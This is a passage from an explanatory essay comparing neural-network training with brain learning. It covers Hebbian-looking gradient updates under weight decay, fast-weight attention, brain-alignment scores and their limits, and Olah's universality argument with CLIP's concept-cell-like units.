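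Suppose a unit's weights are 0.6 and 0.2, its two inputs each have an average square of 1, and their average product is 0.5. With *γ* = 0.01, the average learning signal at balance is (0.006, 0.002) and the average Hebbian update is (0.7, 0.5). The cosine similarity between them is 0.96, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions.

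At exact balance this figure would be the same for any positive *γ*, since *γ* changes only the length of the learning signal. Stronger decay matters because real training is never exactly at balance. Koplow and colleagues prove that

alignment ≥ *A* − (1 + *A*) × *d* / (*γ* × length of the weights)

where *A* is the alignment at balance and *d* is the distance from balance. In the example, with *d* = 0.001, the guaranteed alignment is 0.65. If *γ* were ten times smaller, the formula would give −2.1, which guarantees nothing.

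### How strong the resemblance is in practice

To test the prediction, Koplow and colleagues trained two small networks to reproduce the outputs of another network with random weights. One was a regression network with two hidden layers of 128 units, and the other added a small transformer in front of it. They trained both under each of four rules. The first three were stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a random batch of examples; Adam; and direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error to each hidden layer through fixed random connections. The fourth rule could not learn the task because it never received the targets. It used a separate network with fixed random weights to convert the inputs into weight changes, with signs chosen to push the weights towards a set length.

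The table gives the cosine similarity between the learning signal and the Hebbian update at the end of training, averaged over ten runs:

| Network and rule | No decay | *γ* = 0.00005 | *γ* = 0.0005 | *γ* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, SGD | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Regression, Adam | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.66 | weights fell to zero |
| Regression, direct feedback | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
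| Regression, random rule | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Transformer, SGD | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Transformer, Adam | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.99 | weights fell to zero |
| Transformer, direct feedback | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Transformer, random rule | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

With SGD, the transformer's alignment rises from zero to 0.88 as decay increases. The random rule reaches 0.50 in the regression network. The layer there has 16,384 weights, so two unrelated directions would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.01 of zero. A network that is learning nothing can therefore have a learning signal that looks strongly Hebbian. However, the effect is much weaker for two of the rules in the transformer, so "universal" fairly describes only its direction.

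The trend also appeared in networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, with four different activation functions and up to 50 million weights. Alignment began well before learning had finished. When Koplow and colleagues instead trained the same kind of network with Oja's rule and other Hebbian rules, it classified poorly, and its updates ended up unrelated to the gradient. Gradient descent can therefore produce updates that resemble Hebbian ones, even though the two rules are not interchangeable.

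The resemblance also holds only for the learning signal. The total change, including decay, averages about zero near the end of training, so it cannot be Hebbian on average. In some networks, the changes to individual units alternated between strongly Hebbian and strongly anti-Hebbian and cancelled out over time.

### Noise, and where the pattern breaks

Noise has the opposite effect. Suppose the right output is 1, and random disturbances to the weights make the output 1.5 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The product of the error signal and the output, which determines whether the two updates agree, is −0.5 × 1.5 = −0.75 in the first case and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the second. The average is −0.25, so the learning signal is anti-Hebbian even though the average output is correct. The learning signal mostly shrinks weights that noise has made too large.

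Koplow and colleagues calculate that decay and noise cancel when the decay *γ* is proportional to the variance of the noise, so doubling the typical size of the noise requires four times as much decay. Their regression networks followed this relationship. In much larger networks, and in classification, the researchers struggled to reproduce the effect of noise outside the last few layers.

The networks that did best on new examples generally had an alignment near zero. They also had little noise and little decay, so this doesn't show that avoiding Hebbian updates improves learning. The Hebbian signature was strongest where decay was strong enough to hurt performance, and an engineer would avoid those settings.

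A more serious limitation is that in larger models and with other optimisers, layers were often strongly anti-Hebbian on average, sometimes throughout the network, even with strong decay. Koplow and colleagues suspect that these layers had not reached balance, but have no theory of when this happens. They did not test a large language model, so the results are weak evidence that training such models even looks Hebbian.

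A more basic problem is that the four-step argument works for any set of weights, whether they make a unit respond to faces, to houses or to nothing recognisable. It therefore cannot explain why a unit came to respond to one thing and not another. In a network trained by gradient descent, that explanation still has to come from the errors.

### What a Hebbian-looking synapse says about the brain

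Koplow and colleagues show that an error-driven rule combined with decay can produce the same average pattern as Hebbian learning, so neuroscientists cannot safely treat Hebbian plasticity as evidence against error-driven learning in the brain, as they often have. The researchers suggest that learning signals and decay could be physically separate in a brain, with the signals arriving quickly as electrical activity and the decay happening slowly as synapses shrink. An experiment that captured only the fast part could then find a Hebbian pattern even if the underlying process was not Hebbian.

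The decay argument alone does not explain the results of most experiments on long-term potentiation, in which researchers impose the activity artificially instead of averaging over ordinary experience near balance. Those results remain good evidence of a Hebbian mechanism. But a synapse that multiplies the activity of its two cells could still take part in error-driven learning, if feedback about errors helps to determine when the receiving cell is active.

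Most theories of how a brain could approximate backpropagation involve feedback of this kind. The main obstacle is known as the weight transport problem. If a hidden unit connects to an output with a weight of 0.7, backpropagation multiplies the output's error by the same 0.7 on the way back. A synapse carries signals in one direction, so the brain would need a separate feedback connection of matching strength. Theorists have proposed several ways round this:

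- In feedback alignment, the feedback connections are random and fixed, and the forward weights gradually adjust until the feedback becomes useful.
- John Kolen and Jordan Pollack (1994) applied the same changes to the forward and feedback weights and let both decay. The changes cancel out of the difference between them, so with decay of 1% per step the difference falls to 37% of its original size after 100 steps.
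- In contrastive Hebbian learning, a network makes a Hebbian update while its outputs are held at the right answer and an anti-Hebbian one while it runs freely. These correspond to the two parts of the gradient update above. Xie and Seung (2003) showed that a form of this method is equivalent to backpropagation.

Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio (2025), in *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines*, treat backpropagation and many of its proposed substitutes as versions of one rule. Under this rule, a neuron receives two signals at different times, and a synapse changes according to the input from one and the neuron's response to the other. They prove that such circuits follow a form of the gradient if the synapses for one signal settle and learning in all the neurons pushes the error in the same direction, whether up or down. They argue that Hebbian plasticity may be largely a by-product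 of this process. They also argue that because very different wiring diagrams can satisfy these conditions, anatomy reveals little about the learning rule beyond whether neurons receive the two signals.

They show with proofs and small simulations that such learning is possible, and acknowledge that nobody knows which kind of plasticity dominates in a living brain. Francioni and colleagues recorded dendritic signals in mice that are the sort of second signal the theory requires. These signals differ between neurons, but that alone does not make them gradients.

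Evidence against a purely Hebbian brain would not establish that the brain uses gradient descent, because it could instead learn through a mixture of Hebbian and anti-Hebbian synapses. Ninou and colleagues point out that brains contain both kinds, and that such a mixture need not follow the gradient of any quantity. They reversed the learning rule for some of the connections in simple linear networks, and networks whose hidden layer was more than about three times as large as their input could still settle on correct solutions. In some nonlinear networks, the reversals even sped up learning.

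### Active together without being wired together

The slogan "neurons that fire together, wire together" can also lead people to infer the reverse, that units which are active together must have become connected through that activity. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) provides a good case for examining this inference. It studies Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, often corresponds to a recognisable topic or pattern in the text.

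Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of about 16,000 features were active in each block of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). They then measured how strongly each pair of features went together. Their most successful measure was the phi coefficient:

*φ* = (both × neither − only A × only B) / √(A × not A × B × not B)

Each term is a number of blocks. If A and B are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks and are active together in 60, then *φ* = (60 × 860 − 40 × 40) / 90,000 = 0.56. If they were unrelated, they would be active together in about 10 blocks and *φ* would be close to 0.

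Li and colleagues divided the features into two groups on this basis, one active mainly for code and mathematics and the other for English prose. When they used three groups, the English features split mainly into one set for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. They call the groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain. Features in the same lobe also tended to point in similar directions within the layer's activity. In two tests, this tendency was 954 and 74 standard deviations stronger than in random arrangements. Margins this large rule out chance, but with thousands of features even a modest relationship can produce them.

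These features could be active together without Hebbian wiring. They all belong to the same layer, and units in one layer of a feed-forward network have no connections to each other that joint activity could strengthen. The timing doesn't fit Hebb's idea either, because two features count as active together even if they respond to tokens 200 places apart. A simpler explanation is that code contains both brackets and equals signs. Gradient descent could train a feature for each only because each helps to predict the next token, and both would be active in the same documents.

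That explains the joint activity but not the similar directions. Perhaps features that call for similar predictions end up with similar effects on later layers, or perhaps the autoencoder contributes some of the structure. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms. They also did not ablate the lobes, so their results show which features are active together but not which ones a task needs.

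### Fast weights, where the likeness is literal

Some networks do change weights by multiplying activities, but they do so while the trained network is in use. In a transformer's attention layer, each token produces three lists of numbers: a key, a value and a query. The layer compares the current query with the keys of the tokens so far and adds up their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match. Ordinary attention uses the softmax function to turn the matches into shares. Without softmax, the layer's output is

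*v*₁(*k*₁ · *q*) + *v*₂(*k*₂ · *q*) + … = (*v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + …)*q*

The bracket on the right is a table of weights. Instead of storing every key and value, the layer can keep this one table and update it at each token:

change in the weight from input *j* to output *i* = *vᵢ* × *kⱼ*

An outer product is a table made by multiplying every number in one list by every number in another. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that linear attention, a simplified form of attention that uses outer products, is formally equivalent to a design from the early 1990s. "Slow" weights trained by gradient descent control "fast" weights that change with every input.

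Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, call the update Hebbian-like, and it shares the plain Hebbian rule's weakness. If the key (1, 0) comes with the value (2, 3), the layer stores the pair, and the query (1, 0) retrieves (2, 3). If the same pair occurs again, the query retrieves (4, 6). A refinement called the delta rule subtracts what the table already returns for that key:

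change = *η* × (*vᵢ* − current output *i*) × *kⱼ*

With a step size of 1, the second occurrence of the pair now changes nothing. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) explains that this update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the stored value and the new one. Irie and Gershman report that the delta rule consistently outperforms the additive rule on many tasks, and that a version using Oja's rule did worse than the delta rule on some of them.

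Large models use both kinds of update. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), most of the layers that combine information across tokens in the Nemotron-H models are Mamba-2 layers, which Irie and Gershman classify as the additive rule with decay. In Qwen3.5, three out of four such layers use the delta rule with decay. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that removing the delta-rule layers multiplies perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by more than 35,000, compared with about 82 for removing the ordinary attention layers. There are three times as many delta-rule layers, but the model clearly depends on weights that change during use.

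Even the additive rule differs from Hebb's in that the value *v* comes from the slow weights and is not the output of the connection that changes. Irie and Gershman suggest that in a brain *v* could correspond to the calcium level in the receiving neuron, but they call this speculative.

The network in *Learning to learn with backpropagation of Hebbian plasticity* (Miconi, 2016) matches Hebb's rule more closely. Each connection has a fixed weight plus a plastic part, which is a running average of *x* × *y* multiplied by a plasticity coefficient. Backpropagation sets the fixed weight and the coefficient, and the running average then changes during use. In one task, the network received two random patterns, each once with its label, and then had to label them. Training produced networks in which each of two hidden units had fixed connections from the labels and plastic ones from the pattern.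 A label activated one unit, and the Hebbian change made that unit selective for the pattern shown with the label.

In this network, Hebbian learning created selectivity, but gradient descent determined where it could happen. In a second task, the labels swapped halfway through. Every successful network developed negative plasticity coefficients, which made old associations fade so that new ones could replace them. Training failed when Miconi allowed only positive coefficients.

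Fast weights normally start from zero with each new text, so they hold what the model has just read. A language model's lasting units for grammar or arithmetic must therefore come from its slow weights. Irie and Gershman propose comparing the training of slow weights to evolution, and changes in fast weights to learning during an animal's life. On that comparison, the specialised units in trained networks would correspond to what an animal inherits, whereas the face patches of macaques depend heavily on what the animal has seen.

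### Competition through a shared error

Gradient descent makes ordinary hidden units compete because they share an error, although, unlike competing Hebbian neurons, they do not inhibit one another within a layer.

Suppose hidden units A and B both feed an output that should be 1 for faces. For a face, A outputs 0.6 and has an outgoing weight of 0.6, while B outputs 0.2 and has an outgoing weight of 0.2. The network's output is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, leaving an error of 0.6. Each hidden unit's error signal is this error times its outgoing weight, which gives 0.36 for A and 0.12 for B, so A learns three times as fast as B. A's outgoing weight also grows three times as fast as B's, because the update to each outgoing weight multiplies the error by the unit's output.

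With small steps and this one input, learning stops when A contributes 0.9 of the output and B contributes 0.1. Each unit's contribution reduces the error that trains the other, much as inhibition would. But A's share was also 90% at the start, whereas under strict winner-take-all B would have learned nothing about faces.

If the network also has to recognise houses, then once it gets faces right, the remaining errors come from houses, and those errors train B. Gradient descent can thus push units towards different roles, but it doesn't necessarily give each role to a single unit, because it stops when the combined output is right. This fits the ablation results in which removing a highly selective unit did little harm to the network. It also means similar divisions of labour in a brain and a network could come from different kinds of competition.

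### Measurements that would separate the two

Researchers can read an artificial network's learning rule from its code, but in a brain they would have to change something for which the two explanations predict different results. They could, for example, slow the decay of synapses. If the Hebbian pattern comes only from a balance between learning and decay, it should weaken when a new task upsets the balance or when decay slows, as it vanished from the transformer trained with SGD when *γ* was 0. A synapse with a Hebbian mechanism would continue to strengthen whenever its two cells were active together. It would be hard, though, to slow decay without also affecting the signals that drive learning.

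A more direct test would keep the activity of both cells the same and change what the task requires, as in the three rows of the first table. Francioni and colleagues' brain-computer interface already allows this. Researchers could assign neurons with matching inputs and activity to the interface's helpful and unhelpful groups, and measure their synapses before and after learning. A purely Hebbian rule predicts the same average change in both groups, as does a Hebbian rule with a single reward signal that reaches every neuron equally. An error-driven rule predicts that the two groups will change in opposite directions. The neurons' activity would have to match while the synapses are changing, because feedback that alters a neuron's firing could otherwise make an error-driven change look Hebbian again.

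## What a high similarity score between a network and a brain shows

Most comparisons between networks and brains look only at activity, not at learning. Researchers present the same pictures or sentences to a network and to people or animals, then calculate a brain-alignment score, which measures how well the network's activity predicts the recorded brain activity or how closely the geometry of the two matches. Many claims that a network is "brain-like" rest on such a score.

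### Two scores, and what rotation does to them

The two common scores are linear prediction and representational similarity analysis (RSA). *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) uses both to compare image and video networks with fMRI scans of ten people watching three-second videos. For linear prediction, which is also the method behind the monkey results that Cao and Yamins describe, Höfling and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of a layer's outputs to each voxel's responses to 1,000 videos. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights so that the sum does not fit noise. The score is the share of the variation in the voxel's responses to 102 new videos that the sum explains.

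RSA compares a layer with a brain area without fitting any weights. For each of the 5,151 possible pairs of the 102 videos, the researchers calculate how much the layer's pattern of activity differs between the two videos. They do the same for the brain area, and the score is the correlation between the two lists of differences. The score is high if videos that produce similar activity in the brain area also produce similar activity in the layer.

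Suppose a layer has one unit for faces and one for houses. A rotated copy of the layer outputs 0.8 × face unit + 0.6 × house unit, and −0.6 × face unit + 0.8 × house unit:

| Picture | Original outputs | Rotated outputs | Voxel's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 5, 0 | 4, −3 | 10 |
| House | 0, 5 | 3, 4 | 5 |
| Blank | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The weights 2 and 1 predict the voxel perfectly from the original outputs, as do the weights 2.2 and −0.4 from the rotated ones. The squared weights add up to 5 in both cases, so ridge regression penalises them equally. Rotation also leaves the distances between pictures unchanged, with the face and the house 7.07 apart and each 5 from the blank. Both scores are therefore the same whether or not the layer has a face unit, so neither can show that single units match neurons.

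This example measures difference as ordinary distance. Höfling and colleagues instead use correlation, which rotation can change slightly. But they compress each layer into 5,919 random mixtures of its units before calculating either score, so neither score compares single units. Detecting privileged axes requires a score that changes under rotation.

### The case for the scores

Networks that do their tasks better have tended to get higher similarity scores, even though nobody trained them on brain data. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 594 image networks and 36 language models with brain scans of people looking at photographs, using a score related to RSA. Among the image networks, the score correlated with accuracy at classifying photographs (0.53). Among the language models, it correlated with performance on tests of reasoning and knowledge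 (0.89). In the networks that Shen and colleagues followed through training, the score rose before performance did.

Network layers also match brain areas in roughly the same order, as Cao and Yamins reported for monkeys. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this order in people too, in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*. In the image transformers they studied, lower layers best matched early visual areas, and higher layers areas selective for faces, bodies or scenes. Exceptions included a network trained to outline objects, whose last layer matched early visual cortex. Still, the general order is good evidence that networks and brains both build complex features from simpler ones, as we would expect if hard tasks have few solutions.

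The result for language models is harder to interpret. The models read captions of the photographs, while the people in the scanner saw only the photographs. The language models still scored higher overall than the image networks, and they matched regions outside the brain's language network especially well. The captions describe the scenes in the photographs, so the score probably reflects shared content rather than a shared way of processing language. The models also ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and size might raise both performance and the score. Höfling and colleagues cite work by Linsley and colleagues (2025) in which newer image networks perform better but no longer show better alignment.

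Only a small part of a layer's activity may be responsible for its similarity score. In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) divided the activity of many image networks into more than 200,000 principal components. They measured how well each component could be predicted from other networks and from brain scans of eight people looking at the same photographs. Most components were specific to one network and had little relation to the brain. A few recurred in nearly every network, and brain activity predicted these best. They grouped photographs by content, such as animals or food, and not just by brightness or colour. Keeping fewer than ten components per network barely changed its similarity to the brain.

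So two networks can get the same score from a few shared components and differ in everything else. Each component combines many units, so even the shared ones don't imply matching units. The likeness may not depend on shared tasks, because nine networks of the same design had much the same shared components after learning tasks as different as classifying objects and solving jigsaw puzzles. All nine had learned from natural photographs, though. Untrained networks also shared components, but brain activity predicted those much less well, so learning still mattered.

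### Another brain as the standard

A score of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing what score a second brain would get. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model of the brain should behave like a person or animal, and that its internal activity should resemble a brain's as closely as one brain's activity resembles another's. To test the resemblance, researchers calculate the score between every pair of brains, and between the network and every brain. The network passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of scores and the network's scores are not systematically worse.

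Feather and colleagues report that networks reach about 90% of the between-animal level in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex and in the visual cortex of mice, but fall far short in part of the primate frontal cortex. They treat a nearly perfect result as a reason to design harder benchmarks.

The test has two weaknesses. A network passes when researchers fail to detect a difference, which is more likely with few brains or noisy recordings. The test is also only as strict as the score it uses. With linear prediction, for example, a network with a face unit would get the same result as its rotated copy. Feather and colleagues recommend the strictest comparison that suits the question. For questions about single units, that is a score that pairs them one to one.

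### Different networks with the same score

Höfling and colleagues applied this standard to 47 networks and 19 visual areas. V-JEPA 2, a family of networks that learn by predicting hidden parts of videos, had the highest overall scores. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and VGGT, which learns the three-dimensional structure of scenes, scored nearly as high. The researchers counted a network as tied with the best one if its average score fell within the best network's 95% confidence interval. For most areas, several networks tied, although they differed in design, training data and task.

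How close a network came to the between-person level depended heavily on the score. These are the results for one version of V-JEPA 2, where 1 means that it matched a person's brain as well as another person's brain did:

| Brain area | Linear prediction | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| V3A | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| V8 | 1.17 | 0.56 |
| Fusiform face complex | 0.77 | 0.30 |

A network can match a person's brain responses better than a second person's brain does, because individual scans are noisy and a network's outputs are not. In one temporal area, a CLIP network reached 1.11 times the between-person level but explained only 31% of the variation in the responses. Höfling and colleagues also calculated a stricter standard by averaging the scans of the other nine people, which removes much of the noise, and this standard was substantially higher than the between-person level.

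To separate the tied networks, they introduced alignment pattern analysis. They take one area in one person, such as V1, and calculate its score against each of the 19 areas in another person. The resulting list of 19 scores is the area's alignment pattern. They then calculate the same list for a network layer and correlate the two. An invented example with three areas shows how two networks can tie on V1 and still differ:

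| | Score with V1 | Score with V4 | Score with face area | Correlation with V1's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| Network A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Network B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.06 |

Network B's layer predicts V1 as well as network A's does, but it predicts the other areas just as well, so it has no special relation to V1.

The real patterns were consistent across people. With RSA, the average correlation between one person's pattern and the pattern for the rest of the group was between 0.68 and 0.91, depending on the area. No network reached this level. The networks with the highest scores often did not have the most brain-like patterns, and the V-JEPA networks did poorly for most areas. When Höfling and colleagues required a network to be among the best on both measures, few candidates remained for most areas.

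This is strong evidence that a high score for one area does not make a layer that area's counterpart, but weaker evidence that the networks as a whole are unlike brains. Höfling and colleagues chose each network's layer by its score, so another layer might have had a more brain-like pattern. A transformer's residual stream may also allow one layer to hold what the brain spreads over several areas. Even a brain-like pattern would not show that single units match neurons, because alignment patterns consist of ordinary similarity scores.

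### Good predictions from the wrong network

Researchers can test whether a similarity score identifies the right model by using data from a model they already know. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, did this with 20 image networks and 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures is the odd one out. They fitted each network to the judgments with a linear map. They then used one fitted network to generate artificial judgments, as inconsistent as real ones, and fitted all 20 networks to those from scratch. The network that had generated the judgments was the best predictor of them less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgments.

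The method does much better than guessing, which would be right 5% of the time. But flexible fitting can make the wrong network resemble the right one. The study used choices rather than brain recordings, so the exact error rate may not apply to brain-alignment scores. In real research, the brain itself is not among the candidates, so the best-fitting network is always wrong to some degree.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues examined the units inside a leading model of the mouse visual cortex, which predicts how neurons respond to videos (*How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, 2026). An early stage of the model contained a group of units that were strongly active whatever the stimulus. The mouse's retina has no counterpart to this group. In a late stage, the units fell into tight clusters with almost identical responses, whereas responses in the mouse's primary visual cortex vary continuously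 from neuron to neuron. The model predicted neurons' responses accurately by adding up many of these specialised responses.

The study shows that a model can predict accurately even if its internal organisation differs from the brain's. It is not evidence against convergence in networks trained to see, because this model was trained on the recordings themselves, and the argument from shared tasks gives no reason to expect brain-like inner stages in such a model.

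### Controls for language models

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reached a broader negative result. It used recordings of people listening to natural speech, made with electrodes in or on the brain and with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. A language model's activity counted as evidence of alignment only if it predicted the recordings better than simple properties of the speech did, and better than deliberately wrong predictors, such as random numbers or the model's own activity shifted in time. The time-shifted control matters because two signals that both change slowly can be correlated by chance.

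None of the 414 comparisons passed. Jia rightly concludes that prediction scores are not enough to show alignment. But only 35 of the 414 scores were above zero before any controls, so in most cases there was no successful prediction to explain away. We can infer little from this result about studies in which language models do predict brain activity well, and Jia does not present it as a general conclusion about language models. The method also gave mixed results with real brains. In one dataset, brain activity from one session passed a test of relational patterns against another session, but in a second dataset, comparisons between people failed it.

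### Bowers and colleagues' critique

Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, raise a more basic objection. According to *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, they argue that researchers have not adequately tested networks against the findings of cognitive science. Good performance on photographs does not show which features a network uses. For example, if most photographs of fish also contain water, a network that detects only water could predict the activity of a neuron that responds to fish. To find out which features the network uses, an experimenter has to change one at a time, for instance by showing fish on dry land, and check whether the network and the brain respond alike.

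Malhotra and Bowers (2024) make a related claim, that networks predict the inferior temporal cortex largely because they process backgrounds. Feather and colleagues reply that this part of the brain also carries information about backgrounds, so a good model of it should too. They add that the NeuroAI Turing Test allows for controlled experiments, since researchers can choose any measure and compare the network's result with the variation between individuals. This answers the claim about backgrounds well, but Feather and colleagues accept that a score on ordinary photographs is not enough.

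Networks do pass some controlled tests. In the study of confidence and accuracy, changing the strength of visual stimuli in a way that affects people's confidence and accuracy differently had the same effect on networks. But the study also suggests that this similarity may come from the stimulus itself rather than from a mechanism that people and networks share.

A model's failures can also be ambiguous. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) argued in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* that researchers often don't know which human functions a model needs to reproduce. It is unclear, for example, whether a network that does not reproduce a human visual illusion has failed as a model of vision. Controlled experiments are the right response to Bowers and colleagues' critique, but researchers need to decide in advance which results would count against the model.

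### Whether matching features to areas is circular

Some researchers match parts of a network to parts of the brain directly. Mao and colleagues did this with features from sparse autoencoders, the tool that Li and colleagues used to find "lobes" in a language model. For each voxel, they found the feature whose activity across thousands of photographs was most similar to the voxel's. The highest similarity was 0.76 and the average was 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match. The features matched to the face area responded to faces, and those matched to a scene area responded to scenes.

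The study used the same photographs to choose the features and to score them, which inflates the similarity, though probably not by much. A typical network in the study has about 147,000 features across its layers. Even if none of them were related to a voxel, the best would reach a similarity of about 0.05 by chance over 9,000 photographs. That is well below the observed 0.24, so much of the similarity is real, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of a voxel's variation.

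The agreement about function is more circular. Voxels in the face area respond more to photographs with faces, so the feature most similar to them will almost certainly respond to faces too. Mao and colleagues confirmed on new photographs that the chosen features are face features. But this doesn't make the agreement with the brain independent, because they chose those features for their similarity to voxels that respond to faces. The study shows that the network contains face features, but not that the network is divided in the same way as the brain.

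Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, avoided inflated scores by selecting features on some sentences and scoring them on others. The study used eight listeners, 200 sentences and about 32,000 candidate features. With so few sentences, the best of 32,000 unrelated features would reach a correlation of about 0.3 by chance. On the sentences used for scoring, the selected features predicted brain responses better than mismatched ones did. The best predictors were mostly the features that capture the most general information in the model, which fits Chen and Bonner's finding that a few common components account for most of the similarity.

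For voxels that respond most to difficult sentences, however, the features did not significantly improve predictions beyond surprisal, a single number for how unexpected the words are. A model can therefore predict the responses of part of the brain well just because both vary with how predictable a sentence is.

Another way to reduce circularity is to predict the match in advance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used earlier neuroscience to predict which of five brain regions would go with each of five kinds of meaning, such as emotion or place. They then examined which language-model features predicted which regions. The predicted and observed maps had a rank correlation of 0.72.

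That prediction could have failed, so the result is better evidence than a match chosen after seeing the data. But the map comes from the brain recordings. If a region responds to emotional content, any good measure of emotional content should predict it, even if the model handles emotion and place with the same units. The result shows that the features track meaning, but not that the model has a separate part for each kind of meaning.

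### From prediction to a shared division of labour

A high score on new stimuli supports the claim that researchers can use a network layer to predict a brain area's responses to similar stimuli. Such predictions can help them choose which pictures to show in the next experiment. A high score does not support the claim that the network and the brain use the same mechanism or divide their work in the same way. For example, a network with a face unit and a rotated copy of that network have the same score, but ablating one unit would damage them differently.

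Guo and colleagues replaced some features with their average values and measured how much worse the model then predicted brain activity. This shows which features the prediction depends on, but not which ones are necessary for the model's own task.

Researchers could test for a shared division of labour by using brain scans to find the units or subspace in an image network that best predict activity in the fusiform face area, and doing the same for an area that responds to objects. They would then remove each part separately and measure how well the network still recognises faces and objects, removing random parts of the same size as a control. If the similarity extends to function, removing the part matched to the face area should impair face recognition and spare object recognition, as in some people with prosopagnosia. Removing the part matched to the object area should do the reverse,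 as in the patient CK.

Running this test on many networks would also show whether the similarity score is a reasonable guide to the division of labour. It would be if networks with high scores lost abilities in the same pattern as patients and networks with low scores did not, but not if networks with tied scores lost very different abilities. Even the best outcome would not show that a network and a brain use the same mechanism, because two systems can both process faces separately and still recognise them in different ways. To compare mechanisms, researchers would have to examine the intermediate steps, as Bertram and colleagues did, and check whether changing the same step in both systems has the same effect.

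## How far knowledge of brains is evidence about a trained network

Researchers who study a trained network often know more about brains than about the network. Neuroscientists have described edge detectors, face areas and neurons that respond to a particular person, and researchers can use these findings to guess what a network might contain. They may also be tempted to conclude what a unit does from its resemblance to a familiar neuron, which is riskier.

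### Why Olah came to think the connection is deep

Chris Olah led the interpretability team at OpenAI, which tried to work out how trained networks compute their answers. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), he writes that he once thought the connection between artificial networks and neuroscience was superficial. He changed his mind because he and his colleagues kept finding things inside networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains.

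Chris Olah gives a further reason in the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Networks with different designs and training data develop the same features, and even the same connections between them, which he calls universality. If a structure appears regardless of a network's design, its cause is probably the task or the data, and an animal that sees the same world might develop it too. He describes this last step as tempting, not established.

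He calls the essay a rough note that he might not stand by after more thought, and says that it favours research he took part in. He compares universality to convergent evolution, such as bats and dolphins evolving echolocation separately. But he points out that echolocation is a capability, while two networks with the same internal circuit are more like two species that independently acquired the same mutation. He also warns that interpretability differs from neuroscience, mainly because researchers can read every weight in a network.

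The argument also depends on brains and networks being independent evidence, and they are not entirely independent. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* notes that the visual system inspired the design of convolutional networks, the type used in most of these findings. Some of the similarity could therefore come from the design.

### Edge detectors and concept cells

Hubel and Wiesel found neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to an edge at a particular place and angle. Units in the early layers of image networks do the same, so a prediction based on the cortex would have been right. But much simpler systems also develop edge detectors. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, mention that Olshausen and Field obtained filters like those of the visual cortex by looking for a way to represent natural images with few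 elements active at a time. The match probably reflects what photographs are like, so it gives little reason to expect matches deeper in the network. The comparison also relies on textbook examples of neurons. According to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, neurons with such clear preferences are relatively uncommon even in the visual cortex.

The most recent example in Olah's essay came from the other end of the network. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Some neurons responded to very different pictures of one person, such as Jennifer Aniston or Halle Berry, and the Halle Berry neuron also responded to her written name. Neuroscientists call these concept cells.

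Olah and his colleagues found similar units in CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching pictures with captions. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and a picture of his written name. Another responded to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". The researchers call these multimodal units because they respond to both pictures and text.

This striking likeness would be hard to explain by the design of convolutional networks, but it is easier to explain by CLIP's training. A photograph containing the words "Spider-Man" and a drawing of him probably both have captions about him, so treating the two images alike helps CLIP choose the right caption. People also encounter names and faces together. The shared cause may simply be learning which things occur together, which many kinds of system can do.

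The neurons and the units may also play different roles. The neurons were in the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory, whereas the units help to match a picture with a caption. A patient sees only a limited number of pictures, so a "Jennifer Aniston neuron" may respond to many other things. CLIP's units can also respond to a range of things. Its "morning" unit, for example, responds to alarm clocks, early times of day and pancakes. These findings are evidence that the neurons and units respond selectively, but they don't show how the brain or the network uses those responses.

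### High-low frequency detectors

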